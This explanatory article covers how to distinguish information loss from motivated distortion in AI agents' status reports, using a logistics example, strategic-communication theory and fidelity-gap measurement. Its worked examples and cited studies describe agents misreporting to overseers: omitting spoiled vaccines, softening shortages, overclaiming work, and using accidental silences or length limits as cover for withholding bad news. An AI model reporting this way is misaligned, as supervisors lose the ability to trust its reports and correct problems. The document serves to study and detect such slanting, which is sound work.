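# Telling information loss from motivated distortion in reports by AI agents

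## What separates lost information from slanted information?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. A long task leaves a log of thousands of lines. The person responsible seldom reads the log and relies instead on the agent's report, which has to leave most of it out. The report may omit something because there was no room for it or because it was bad news, and in some cases of omitted bad news the agent stood to gain from the omission. These causes can produce the same text but need different fixes.

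The reporter is the agent or person who writes a report, and the reader is whoever acts on it. The source record is all the evidence the reporter had, such as logs, tool outputs and reports from subordinates. A finding is one checkable statement in that record, which can be favorable, adverse or neutral to the reader's goals.

In many systems, worker agents each do part of a job, a coordinating agent (often called an orchestrator) condenses their reports, and a human supervisor reads the result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, in which a lead agent splits up the user's question, subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings, and the lead agent writes the answer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, also gives each part of a large job to a subagent that reports back, according to the company's *Working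 with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. A layer is a step at which an agent or person rewrites a report before passing it on.

People who read the final report often cannot see the layers of agents it passed through. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports that in most deployed systems with an orchestrator, the orchestrator filters or edits messages without attribution, and worker agents and end users do not know it exists. Some designs do show where an answer came from. In the mine control room described in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026), the orchestrator cites the subagent calls behind every answer it gives the human dispatcher.

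### Ten findings in four sentences

Suppose a logistics agent oversees a week of deliveries to three remote bases, and its source record holds ten findings, seven favorable and three adverse. The setting is fairly ordinary. Konkel (2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that the US agency had nearly 200 agentic bots running autonomously by September 2026.

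1. The fuel convoy reached all three bases on schedule.
2. Food stocks cover 30 days at every base.
3. Transport came in 6 percent under budget.
4. The new tire supplier passed its inspection.
5. The warehouse count matched the database.
6. Two trucks came back from repair a day early.
7. All drivers hold current licenses.
8. North Base will run out of water filters in 9 days, and the next shipment is 14 days away.
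9. A refrigerator failed and 400 vaccine doses spoiled.
10. The only crane at the port is out of order, with no repair date.

The coordinating agent accepts four sentences. If the logistics agent picks its four without regard to whether the news is good or bad, a typical result is this:

> The fuel convoy reached all three bases on schedule. Transport came in 6 percent under budget. The warehouse count matched the database. North Base will run out of water filters in 9 days, and the next shipment is 14 days away.

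The report leaves out six of the ten findings, two of them serious. This is compression loss, which happens when information drops out because a report is shorter than its source record. The report keeps three of the seven favorable findings and one of the three adverse ones, which is as even as the loss can be when it must keep or drop whole sentences.

Now suppose the agent has a habit of keeping whatever comes first in the record, and the logging software happens to write routine deliveries first and exceptions last:

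> The fuel convoy reached all three bases on schedule. Food stocks cover 30 days at every base. Transport came in 6 percent under budget. The new tire supplier passed its inspection.

A report can lose all the bad news even when the agent gains nothing by leaving it out. Suppose an agent keeps only the early entries in a log, and the software logs exceptions last. The report omits all three adverse findings, but the same habit would have kept them if the software had logged exceptions first. Directional loss is loss that falls more on one kind of news than on another, whatever its cause.

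For the last version, suppose the operator grades the agent by the share of its reports that the supervisor closes without a follow-up question:

> The fuel convoy reached all three bases on schedule. Food stocks cover 30 days at every base. Transport came in 6 percent under budget. Water filters at North Base are somewhat low.

The vaccine and the crane are absent because they would have prompted questions, and the filter shortage has lost its deadline for the same reason. This is motivated distortion: directional loss or misstatement that occurs because it serves an interest of the reporter, or because training rewarded it, and that changes when the incentive changes. (Whether a trained model can have a motive in any fuller sense is a separate question.)

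The retention rate is the share of findings of a given kind that appear in the report, and the fidelity gap is the retention rate of favorable findings minus that of comparable adverse ones. The gap is 3/7 − 1/3, or about 10 percentage points, for the even version and 4/7 − 0, or about 57 points, for the version that follows the order of the log. The motivated version has the same gap as the even one because a simple count includes "somewhat low" as a retained finding.

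The labels above depend on how each text was produced, but a supervisor has only the text. The report with four pieces of good news could have been produced in at least three ways. A reporter that picked four of the ten findings at random would miss all three adverse ones in 35 of the 210 possible draws, or one in six. A reporter that followed the order of the log would write the same report every time, and one that gains from an unquestioned report could easily write it too. Even the softened sentence about filters could have been written to save space, since "somewhat low" is much shorter than the original.

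A long run of cheerful reports soon rules out loss that falls evenly on good and bad news, because random selection would produce three such reports in a row, from three records like this one, only once in 216 tries. Checking this requires the source records, since a run of good reports might just reflect a run of good weeks. But no number of reports written under the same conditions can separate a habit of keeping the top of the log from a wish to avoid questions, because both drop bad news week after week. To separate them, the operator has to change a condition. If the bad news returns when the operator shuffles the log, the order of the log was the cause. If it returns when the operator stops grading the agent on whether its reports go unquestioned, the grading was the cause. The operator can compare the result of the second change with the baseline gap, which is the fidelity gap of a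 reporter who has no stake in the outcome and works from the same source under the same length limit.

### Slanting, lying and being wrong

A reporter can slant a report in several ways. Softening keeps a finding but understates its severity, certainty or urgency, with a phrase such as "somewhat low". Strategic omission leaves out a finding because of the effect it would have on the reader. Fabrication states as fact something that the reporter's own reading of the evidence does not support. For example, an agent that has just read that North Base has nine days of water filters might report that it has 90. Overclaiming, a kind of fabrication that matters especially for agents, is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.

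People do all of this too. For *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) interviewed 95 people connected with nine government software projects in one US state. They distinguish withholding (deliberately leaving out relevant facts) from misrepresentation (misstating the condition of the work, or the size and causes of its problems). On one project, managers answered only the questions the auditors asked and called this "self-censoring". On another, managers reported incomplete work as complete and moved the unfinished part into a new "phase 2", out of the auditors' sight.

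*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts misleading language model outputs into fabrication, omission and what it calls pragmatic distortion, in which true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Softening is mostly a form of pragmatic distortion. Of the 50 existing benchmarks the paper reviews, all test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three address pragmatic distortion. Researchers therefore know least about the forms of slanting that survive a fact-check. This is partly because testers can't score an omission until they specify what the report should have contained. A source record with classified findings provides that specification.

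For each form of slanting, an honest mistake can produce an identical sentence. An agent may understate a shortage because it misjudged how fast the base uses filters. It may leave out the crane because it did not realize that the next shipment depends on it. It may write "90 days" because it mistook the log's count of single filters for a count of boxes of ten. In each case the agent reported what it believed, but it had misread the facts.

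One way to tell lost information from slanted information is to build a test in which ignorance is not a plausible explanation. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), the system message describes a hidden wrongdoing by the agent, and a grading model checks what the agent tells a user about the resulting problem. The grader marks fabrication only if the agent asserts a false fact; omission or hedging alone does not count. A separate check covers misdirection, where the agent emphasizes innocent explanations, and an agent can fail it even after admitting the act.

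Another way is to ask the agent afterwards. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a scorer to compare an agent's statements with ground-truth documents, then asks the agent whether it made false statements. The paper treats false claims that the agent acknowledges as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and those it does not acknowledge as an upper bound on hallucination, or sincere falsehood. These bounds hold only if an agent that admits a falsehood knew of it at the time, and it may have noticed only when asked to look back. The admissions are also noisy. In 2,768 transcripts the agent admitted a falsehood although the scorer had flagged none, and a second check found that 1,973 of those admissions named no verifiable falsehood. An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23 percent of the scorer's flags were wrong. The scorer also ignores omission and emphasis by design, so neither bound covers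 the four cheerful sentences about the fuel convoy.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts and fill in something plausible. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. Shi and colleagues count only the third case as strategic deception, which requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects the output on that basis. Motivated distortion is a broader category that also includes the second case, where the relevant incentive is the one in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the distinction depends on the best-supported explanation for the output, not on the output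 itself. That seems right, and it applies to reports as much as to advice.

### A red status in three stages

Research on software projects distinguishes misreading a project's status from slanting the report of it. *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting* (Snow and Keil, 2002) proposed a two-stage model in which a project manager first works out how the project is doing and then decides what to tell management. A companion article, *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (online 2015), calls fallibility in the first stage "error", the tendency to slant the perceived status "bias", and their combined effect "distortion". It found that distortion could produce very large differences between true and reported status, and that the level of bias strongly influenced their size. These results come from a probabilistic model and depend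 on its inputs. However, Keil and colleagues also summarize project managers' own estimates, which put bias in 60 percent of status reports on high-risk projects.

(The word "distortion" has no settled meaning in this literature. For Fulk and Mani, who studied messages from subordinates to superiors, it covers any modification of a message, so that an honest summary would count.)

A manager who reports one color for one project has little to compress. An agent with ten findings and four sentences does, so the model needs a stage between perceiving and slanting. Take 100 weeks in which the water supply at North Base is truly red, the usual code for serious trouble. In 10 of them the agent misreads the stock figures and believes all is well, which is error. In the other 90 it has the red status in hand, but it keeps only four findings in ten, whatever their kind, so the red status drops out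 in 54 weeks. That is compression. In 9 of the remaining 36 weeks the agent turns red into something milder because red would cost it points, which is bias. The red status reaches the reader in 27 weeks:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.27

Swapping the last two factors doesn't change the product. An agent that keeps three-quarters of its findings when it shortens, and then slants 60 percent of the remaining red ones, also delivers 27 red reports in 100 weeks. The two agents' totals start to differ when a condition changes.

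| | Heavy shortening, light slant | Light shortening, heavy slant |
|---|---|---|
| Red status survives shortening | 40% | 75% |
| Red status then survives slanting | 75% | 40% |
| Red status reaches the reader | 27% | 27% |
| The same, with no length limit | 67.5% | 36% |
| The same, with no stake in the outcome | 36% | 67.5% |

Comparing how much good and bad news gets through also helps separate loss from slant. Suppose the agents misread good news as often as bad news and never slant it. The heavy shortener then delivers 36 percent of the good news and the heavy slanter 67.5 percent, while each delivers 27 percent of the bad news. The fidelity gap is 9 points for the shortener and about 40 for the slanter. This comparison fails if shortening removes more of one kind of news than the other, as with the agent that keeps the top of the log, because that creates a gap without any slant.

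The arithmetic also assumes that the stages are independent, which may not be true of real reporters. An agent with a stake in the outcome can slant a report by choosing what to cut, and a length limit gives it an excuse for the cuts. Removing the limit would then reduce the slant as well, so the table would count some of the damage caused by the stake as damage caused by shortening.

Each additional layer of reporting loses more information. If the coordinating agent treats the logistics agent's report the same way the heavy shortener treated its log, 27 percent becomes about 7 percent. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs hypothesized that government officials inevitably distort what they pass upward, that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level, and that the top may end up with an overly optimistic picture. He derived this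 from the premise that officials act partly in their own interest. But he also recognized, in a later passage paraphrased in Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), that repeated condensing by many officials is enough to produce significant distortion, even without self-interest.

Information loss and motivated distortion could both have played a part in a first-hand account in *Project Status Reports*. A software team reported serious problems. Its project manager summarized this by saying that the team found the project challenging, the next manager up wrote that the team enjoyed the challenges, and the chief information officer received a green status for a red project. The narrator blames spin and office politics, but either manager could have said that he was only being brief.

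The difference matters a lot to whoever has to fix such a chain. For the heavy slanter in the table, lifting the length limit raises the number of red reports from 27 to 36 in 100 weeks, while removing its stake raises it to 67 or 68. For the heavy shortener, lifting the length limit is the more effective repair.

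## What does theory predict when the reporter has an interest?

A reporter with no stake in the outcome still has to choose what to cut, and information theory sets a limit on how well anyone can do this. Call an entry in the source record U and the reader's picture of it V, and let an error function d(U, V) put a cost on every mismatch between them. The rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits per entry that keeps the average cost at or below a limit D:

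R(D) = min I(U; V), over all ways of reporting whose average cost is at most D

Here I(U; V) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which V reduces uncertainty about U. The limit applies to long records whose entries the reporter encodes together. An honest summarizer approaches the same trade-off in reverse, using a fixed amount of space to make the reader's error as small as possible.

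Suppose 30 percent of the entries in a long log are adverse, the rest are favorable, and all labeling errors are equally bad. Labeling every entry correctly takes 0.88 bits per entry. If one label in ten can be wrong, 0.41 bits are enough. The code that uses the fewest bits then mislabels 25 percent of the adverse entries and less than 4 percent of the favorable ones, because a reader without enough information makes fewer errors by assuming the more common kind. An honest reporter therefore produces a fidelity gap of about 21 percentage points here, even though it gains nothing from the gap.

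The gap depends on how the error function weights different errors. If missing an adverse entry is three times as bad for the reader as a false alarm, a reader with no report should assume that every entry is adverse, and a very short honest report will lose mostly good news. The baseline gap can therefore be positive or negative, and it should not be assumed to be zero. If the operator counts all errors equally but the reader cares mainly about adverse entries, even a perfectly honest summarizer will produce favorable summaries.

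### Loss along a chain of agents

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, apply this kind of analysis to AI agents that pass messages to one another. One of their measures is logarithmic loss: the final reader assigns a probability to each possible outcome and pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Let Y be the outcome, H the original evidence and M the message that arrives. The expected cost of relying on the message instead of the evidence is then exactly

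I(Y; H | M)

The information loss is the conditional mutual information, which is the information about the outcome that the evidence contains and the message lacks. For example, suppose a reader of the log would be 90 percent sure of a water shortage in half of all weeks and 90 percent sure of no shortage in the other half. A report that never mentions water leaves the reader at 50 percent every week, so it loses 0.53 bits a week.

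When each agent sees only the previous agent's message, the losses at the handoffs add up. None of these losses can be negative, because an agent can at best pass on everything it received and cannot restore what an earlier agent dropped. Ao and colleagues also prove that a network of agents without new evidence cannot outperform a single ideal decision-maker who sees everything the network saw. Extra agents raise this limit only if they bring in new information, such as the result of a database lookup.

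Their experiments show how much information can be lost when no agent has a motive to distort it. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, answered 90.7 percent of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly when it saw them directly. Accuracy fell to 41.2 percent with a relay of two agents and to 22.5 percent with five, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A reader who suspected the agents of hiding something would have been wrong. The set-up was harsh, though, because the first agent was told to analyze the question without answering it and the later agents never saw the question.

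Conditional mutual information measures how much information a message lost, regardless of the direction or cause of the loss. A report that hides shortages and a report that garbles the stock figures at random can lose the same number of bits. The formula also assumes a reader who knows how the reporter writes and draws the right conclusion from each message. A reader who takes a slanted report at face value loses more information than the formula gives.

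### When reporter and reader count errors differently

This framework can represent the reporter's interest as a second error function. In *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication*, Le Treust and Tomala (2020) give the reporter and the reader separate error functions and compare four cases that differ in who can commit to a rule before the evidence comes in.

If the reporter and the reader cooperate, they choose their rules together, and the only constraint is Shannon's limit that the reader cannot get more information about the source than the channel can carry. If the reporter commits, it announces how it will report, and the reader chooses its best response. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. If the reader commits, it announces how it will act on each message, and the reporter then sends the message that serves it best. For example, a supervisor might declare that any base whose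 report gives no stock figure will be inspected. If neither commits, each side's rule must be the best reply to the other's. Economists call this cheap talk.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that advice from language models is cheap talk, because the models write it after seeing the evidence and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. That holds for any single report, but a supervisor who has compared thousands of a model's reports with the logs knows the model's policy fairly well. If the operator also keeps the model fixed, the situation is closer to the case where the reporter has committed to a policy.

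A reporter's open commitment to a reporting rule is a weak safeguard against distortion. Suppose a base has a supply problem in 60 weeks out of 100. The supervisor investigates whenever a problem is more likely than not, and the agent wants to avoid investigations. If the agent reports honestly, it avoids them in the 40 good weeks. If it instead openly commits to writing "all well" in the 40 good weeks and in 39 of the bad ones, the chance of a problem after "all well" is 39 in 79, just under half. The supervisor's best response, even knowing the rule, is not to investigate in any of those 79 weeks.

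The agent's rule conveys 0.18 bits a week, where an honest yes or no would convey 0.97. This fits a general point in Le Treust and Tomala (2019), *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder*: a reporter with its own error function aims to control what the reader believes, which can take a fixed amount of information. If the channel could carry more, the reporter does best to leave the rest unused. When the reporter's error function matches the reader's, the solution is the honest one. An honest reporter can usually find something useful to put in spare space, so empty space in a report is some evidence of an interest, but it is weak because readers are busy and often ask for brevity.

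Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rate-Distortion Theory for Strategic Semantic Communication* that, in some cases, committing to a rule leaves the reporter worse off by its own measure.

### A reporter who wants to look 0.1 better

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the case without commitment, and economists have used their model ever since. Its central theorem is correct, but the proof needed a repair, which Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied. In a standard version, the condition of a base is a number between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The reader estimates this number, and the reader's loss is the square of the estimate's error. The reporter wants the estimate to equal the true condition plus a bias b, and the reporter's loss is the square of the estimate's distance from that target. With b = 0.1, the reporter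 always wants the base to look 0.1 better than it is.

An honest reporter with only two messages, "bad" and "good", switches from one to the other at 0.5. The reader then estimates 0.25 or 0.75, and the mean squared error is 1/48, or about 0.021. Without a report, the error would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

The interested reporter will not keep to that cut. When the base is at 0.45, the reporter would like the reader to believe 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it writes "good". If the reader goes on trusting the old cut, the reporter writes "good" for everything above 0.4. Once the reader notices, it lowers its estimates to 0.2 and 0.7. But this makes "bad" more damaging than before, and the reporter moves the cut down again, to 0.35 and then to 0.325. The process settles at 0.3. There the reader estimates 0.15 or 0.65, and a reporter whose base is at exactly 0.3, and who would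 like the reader to believe 0.4, is equally far from both. The mean squared error is

(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

Every week between 0.3 and 0.5, which the honest cut would label "bad", is now labeled "good". These are two-fifths of the below-average weeks, and no above-average week has moved the other way. By now both sides understand "good" to mean anything above 0.3, so the reader isn't deceived.

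A longer report would not convey more information. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give the formulas for this version of the model, in which the reporter divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. Each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it, or the reporter would have an incentive to claim the next one up. The range can hold at most two intervals when b = 0.1 and at most seven when b = 0.01. When b is 0.25 or more, no message conveys any information.

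So a supervisor who reads "supplies broadly adequate" can't assume that the length limit made the report vague, because an agent with a full page and a moderate bias would be equally vague. The two causes do produce different patterns. At b = 0.04 the interested reporter uses four intervals, with widths of 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, while an honest reporter with four messages makes each 0.25 wide. The interested reporter is precise about disasters and very vague about anything that could pass for good. Someone with the source records could check for this pattern. They could also lift the length limit, which would make an honest report more precise but not an interested one.

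In equilibrium, a reader who knows about the bias makes estimates that are right on average but crude. If the reader instead trusts whatever number the reporter states, the reporter adds 0.1 to the truth, and the reader is too optimistic by 0.1 nearly every week. Yet the trusting reader's mean squared error is only about 0.01, a third of the knowing reader's. Suspicion increases this error because the reporter responds to it by revealing less.

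The comparison looks different once a decision depends on the estimate. Suppose a base needs an emergency shipment whenever its condition is below 0.2. The trusting reader sees a figure above 0.2 whenever the true one is above 0.1, and so fails to send half of the needed shipments. The knowing reader sends one after every "bad" report, which covers every emergency but wastes one shipment in three. The knowing reader is uninformed, but the trusting reader is misled, which is probably worse for a base that may run out of water. Trust is also common. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research in which people relied too heavily on messages even though they knew the sender's incentives.

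### What silence means

In cheap talk models, a reporter can say anything. The other main branch of the theory, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, assumes that the reporter can withhold information but cannot lie. This assumption suits an agent whose statements a supervisor can check against the log, because the supervisor would catch a false statement more easily than an omission.

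Suppose again that the state lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can either reveal it or stay silent. If the reader takes silence to mean an average week, 0.5, every agent with better news will speak. Silence then comes only from weeks below 0.5, so the reader should take it to mean 0.25. Now agents with news between 0.25 and 0.5 do better to speak, which lowers the reader's estimate of the silent weeks to 0.125. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only agents with the very worst news stay silent.

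In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version of the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and credited Grossman with essentially the same argument. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. If this carried over to AI agents, a skeptical supervisor would be enough to prevent strategic omission.

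But the argument works only if the buyer can tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations, as when the logistics agent has ten findings and four sentences. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the k most favorable observations, and the buyer, who knows how many there were, concludes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. The logistics agent would likewise write four favorable sentences in any week with at least four favorable findings. The supervisor could infer that the other six findings are less favorable, but not whether they include spoiled vaccine. A length limit is thus enough to stop the unraveling of individual findings, even with a fully skeptical reader.

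Unraveling also fails when the reporter might have had nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) summarizes the explanation now associated with him. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to be uninformed.

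Let q be the probability that the agent has nothing to report. In the remaining weeks it speaks if its news is better than what the reader would infer from silence. At the threshold t the two are equal:

t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

The right-hand side is the reader's estimate after silence. It averages the accidental silences, in which the state is 1/2 on average, with the deliberate ones, in which it lies somewhere between 0 and t. Rearranged, this is

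q × (1/2 − t) = (1 − q) × t²/2

which is the equation that Bertomeu and colleagues give, with a uniform state and no cost of disclosure. When the agent has nothing to report in 25 percent of weeks, t is 1/3. The agent withholds all news below 1/3, which happens in a third of the 75 weeks in 100 when it has any. That makes 25 deliberate silences to go with the 25 accidental ones, and half of all silences are strategic.

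| Weeks in 100 with nothing to report | Agent withholds news below | Weeks withheld | Silent weeks in all | Strategic share of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1/3 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1/6 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 1 | 1/11 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

Accidental loss makes deliberate omission easier to hide. In the top row, the agent can hide fairly bad news because the reader has to allow for the possibility that a tool call failed. In the bottom row, accidents are rare, so the reader takes silence as a strong sign of bad news and the agent hides only the worst. A more reliable reporting system therefore reduces both accidental loss and deliberate omission. Going from the first row to the second removes 21 accidental silences and 9 deliberate ones.

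The last column moves the other way. As accidents become rarer, a supervisor who investigates the remaining silences will find that a larger share of them are deliberate, even though there is less concealment overall. This larger share does not show that the agents have become less honest.

Accidental losses further up the chain also make withholding harder to detect. If a coordinating agent loses 9 percent of the messages it receives, regardless of content, the reader at the top cannot tell a lost message from one the logistics agent never sent. The threshold for withholding is then about 0.23. With three such layers, the combined loss is about 25 percent and the threshold rises to 0.33. Longer chains lose more information, as Downs observed of government offices, and in this model they also make withholding safer for the agent at the bottom.

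Failed tool calls are only one thing that can give an agent cover for withholding bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues show that Dye's model is a special case of a theory in which disclosure has a random cost that only the reporter knows; in Dye's model, that cost is either zero or infinite. If a hard length limit cuts off a finding, the finding could count as having infinite cost, provided that the agent did not choose what to cut. A fixed cost is also enough to produce silence, even if the agent is always informed. With a uniform state and a cost of 0.05 per disclosure, the agent withholds news below 0.1 because revealing it isn't worth the cost. A training penalty on long reports might work the same way. It would appear neutral, but if the agent also wanted to look good, the penalty would suppress mainly bad news.

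Some bad news in a report does not prove that the reporter is candid. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the reporter holds a dated series of good and bad signals and can disclose the most recent ones while concealing everything earlier. For some values of the model's parameters, a reporter whose only signal is bad discloses it in every equilibrium, even though it could stay silent and silence looks better at face value. Likewise, an agent that mentions one late delivery may have found that a report with no bad news would hurt it more.

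### Do language models play these strategies?

Every result so far with an interested reporter assumes that the reporter does what is best for itself given the reader's response, and most also assume that the reader understands this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested the first assumption by having eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, play the Crawford–Sobel game. Each prompt told the model the state, the payoff rule and its own bias, and asked for a single message. The final data set contains about 39,600 messages.

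The models hardly ever played the equilibrium unprompted. Instead, they reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 is full revelation and 0 is an empty message, the models scored 0.82 at the largest bias (0.12), where the equilibrium allows 0.18. The results were almost the same whether the prompt emphasized honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff. These averages exclude one of the eight models, Llama 3.3 70B, because it too often ignored the required format.

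Lack of ability doesn't explain this, at least for the four reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering). When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, while the four non-reasoning models never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the textbook solution instead of deriving it. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals as a control, only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true partition instead at a notable rate, in 9 to 35 percent of its messages.

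This experiment does not establish that the models are honest. The reader was a statistical procedure that learned each model's habits from its messages and the true states. It could subtract their exaggeration, so exaggerating gained the models nothing, and being vague would have left them worse off. At a bias of 0.12, a model that reveals everything has a loss of 0.014 by its own measure, while one that plays the equilibrium has a loss of about 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits them. Real reports also differ from the game because they are written in prose and nobody gives the agent its bias as a number.

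Taken at face value, though, the result changes what a supervisor should look for. An agent that adds a constant to the truth softens its findings but preserves all the information in them. A reader who takes the figures literally will be wrong by the full constant, always in the agent's favor, but one with enough source records can estimate the constant and subtract it. The equilibrium predicts vague reports that no reader can make more precise, whereas these models produced precise reports that were wrong by a predictable amount, which is much easier to correct.

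Models also seem to be bad at concealing information. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) had language model agents play the Chameleon game, in which all players but one know a secret and must find the one who doesn't without giving the secret away. The agents could identify the chameleon, but they lost because their answers revealed too much. The game is quite different from a status report, since the agents were hiding a secret from a rival and had no bad news of their own to hide. The same study found that the degree of concealment corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and that shifting the activity along this direction made the agents conceal more than instructions could. Developers can therefore change a model's tendency to reveal too much, deliberately or by accident.

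The assumption about readers matters just as much when the reader is a language model. Suppose a coordinating agent treats a missing item as no news and keeps its estimate at 0.5. An interested agent reporting to it can then safely withhold everything under 0.5. With 4 accidental silences in 100 weeks, the interested agent withholds news in 48 weeks, compared with 16 when the reader is skeptical. Milgrom's result depends on that skepticism, which also limits the damage in Dye's. The coordinating agent would have to get it from its training or instructions.

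An agent can reach equilibrium play without reasoning strategically. The cut in the two-message example moved from 0.5 to 0.3 through small adjustments, and training makes similar adjustments. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement-learning agents played the same game repeatedly and their messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew. The eight language models had not been trained by playing the game. A model whose reward depends on how supervisors react to its reports does receive this kind of training, and it may learn to be vague if those supervisors learn to discount its exaggerations.

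## How can the fidelity of good and bad news be measured?

An operator who keeps the logs can measure how much of the good news and how much of the bad news reaches the reader. Before reading the report, the operator lists what the reporter could have included, then checks off the items that appear in it.

### From log to score sheet

The operator first splits the source record into findings, which can be its sentences or smaller facts that a language model extracts. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a system that flags omissions in model-written hospital summaries, uses sentences. Splitting by rule into sentences gives the same result every time and preserves the wording, whereas a model that extracts facts may drop or alter some. But some sentences need to be split further because they contain both good and bad news, such as "the convoy arrived on time and lost a truck".

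The list has to come from the record itself, not from someone else's summary of it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore had a model extract the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. On consultations that people wrote for the test, extractions that passed a quality check recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed.

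Raters who have not seen the report then mark whether each finding is good or bad news and how important it is. They should not see the report first because a rater who knows that it omits the crane may find reasons why the crane hardly matters. The raters also need to know the reader's goals, because two idle trucks are bad news for a supervisor who is behind on deliveries but good news for one who needs spares.

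Graders need a written rubric to rate importance consistently. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the severity of the same details without a rubric, the models' agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a rubric, two models reached 0.66, though they were a different pair grading a larger set of details.

Next, the operator matches each adverse finding, where possible, to a favorable one of similar importance, length and position in the log. Some of the worst news, such as 400 spoiled vaccine doses, will have no favorable counterpart and can't enter the comparison. The operator should still note what happened to it in the agent's report, since the reader cares about it most.

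No one opens the report until this point. A scorer then marks each finding as kept, softened, dropped or inverted, where inverted means the report states the opposite, for example that the crane is working. Lin and colleagues used a similar scale with three levels (absent, indirectly covered, directly stated). Two clinicians who scored 300 sentences independently agreed at a kappa of 0.65, while the model that labeled the full data set agreed with them at only 0.45 and 0.41, which is a reason to have people score at least a sample.

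Measuring softening requires a finer scale. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in certainty by showing a model the original and rewritten texts as "A" and "B", without saying which was which. The model chose among five answers, scored from −2 (the original is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain). They asked again with the order reversed and counted contradictory answers as a tie. The same procedure could measure changes in severity or urgency.

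A single certainty rating is weak evidence. The 129 people who judged certainty for Belem and colleagues agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale similar to kappa). The model's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the model can reasonably replace one rater but not a panel.

### A gap of 12 points

Suppose the operator has scored a batch of reports by the logistics agent that contains 200 favorable findings and 200 matched adverse ones.

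| | Favorable | Adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at full strength | 154 | 105 |
| Softened | 10 | 35 |
| Dropped | 35 | 58 |
| Inverted | 1 | 2 |
| Retention rate (kept or softened) | 82% | 70% |

The fidelity gap is 82 − 70 = 12 percentage points. If every softened finding lost one step on the five-point scale, the mean change in severity is −10/164 = −0.06 for the surviving favorable findings and −35/140 = −0.25 for the surviving adverse ones. The operator needs both measures. If only findings kept at full strength were counted, the gap would be 24.5 points, about twice as large.

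With 200 findings of each kind, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.042

The 95 percent interval is 12 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 to 20 points, so this agent almost certainly passes on more good news than bad.

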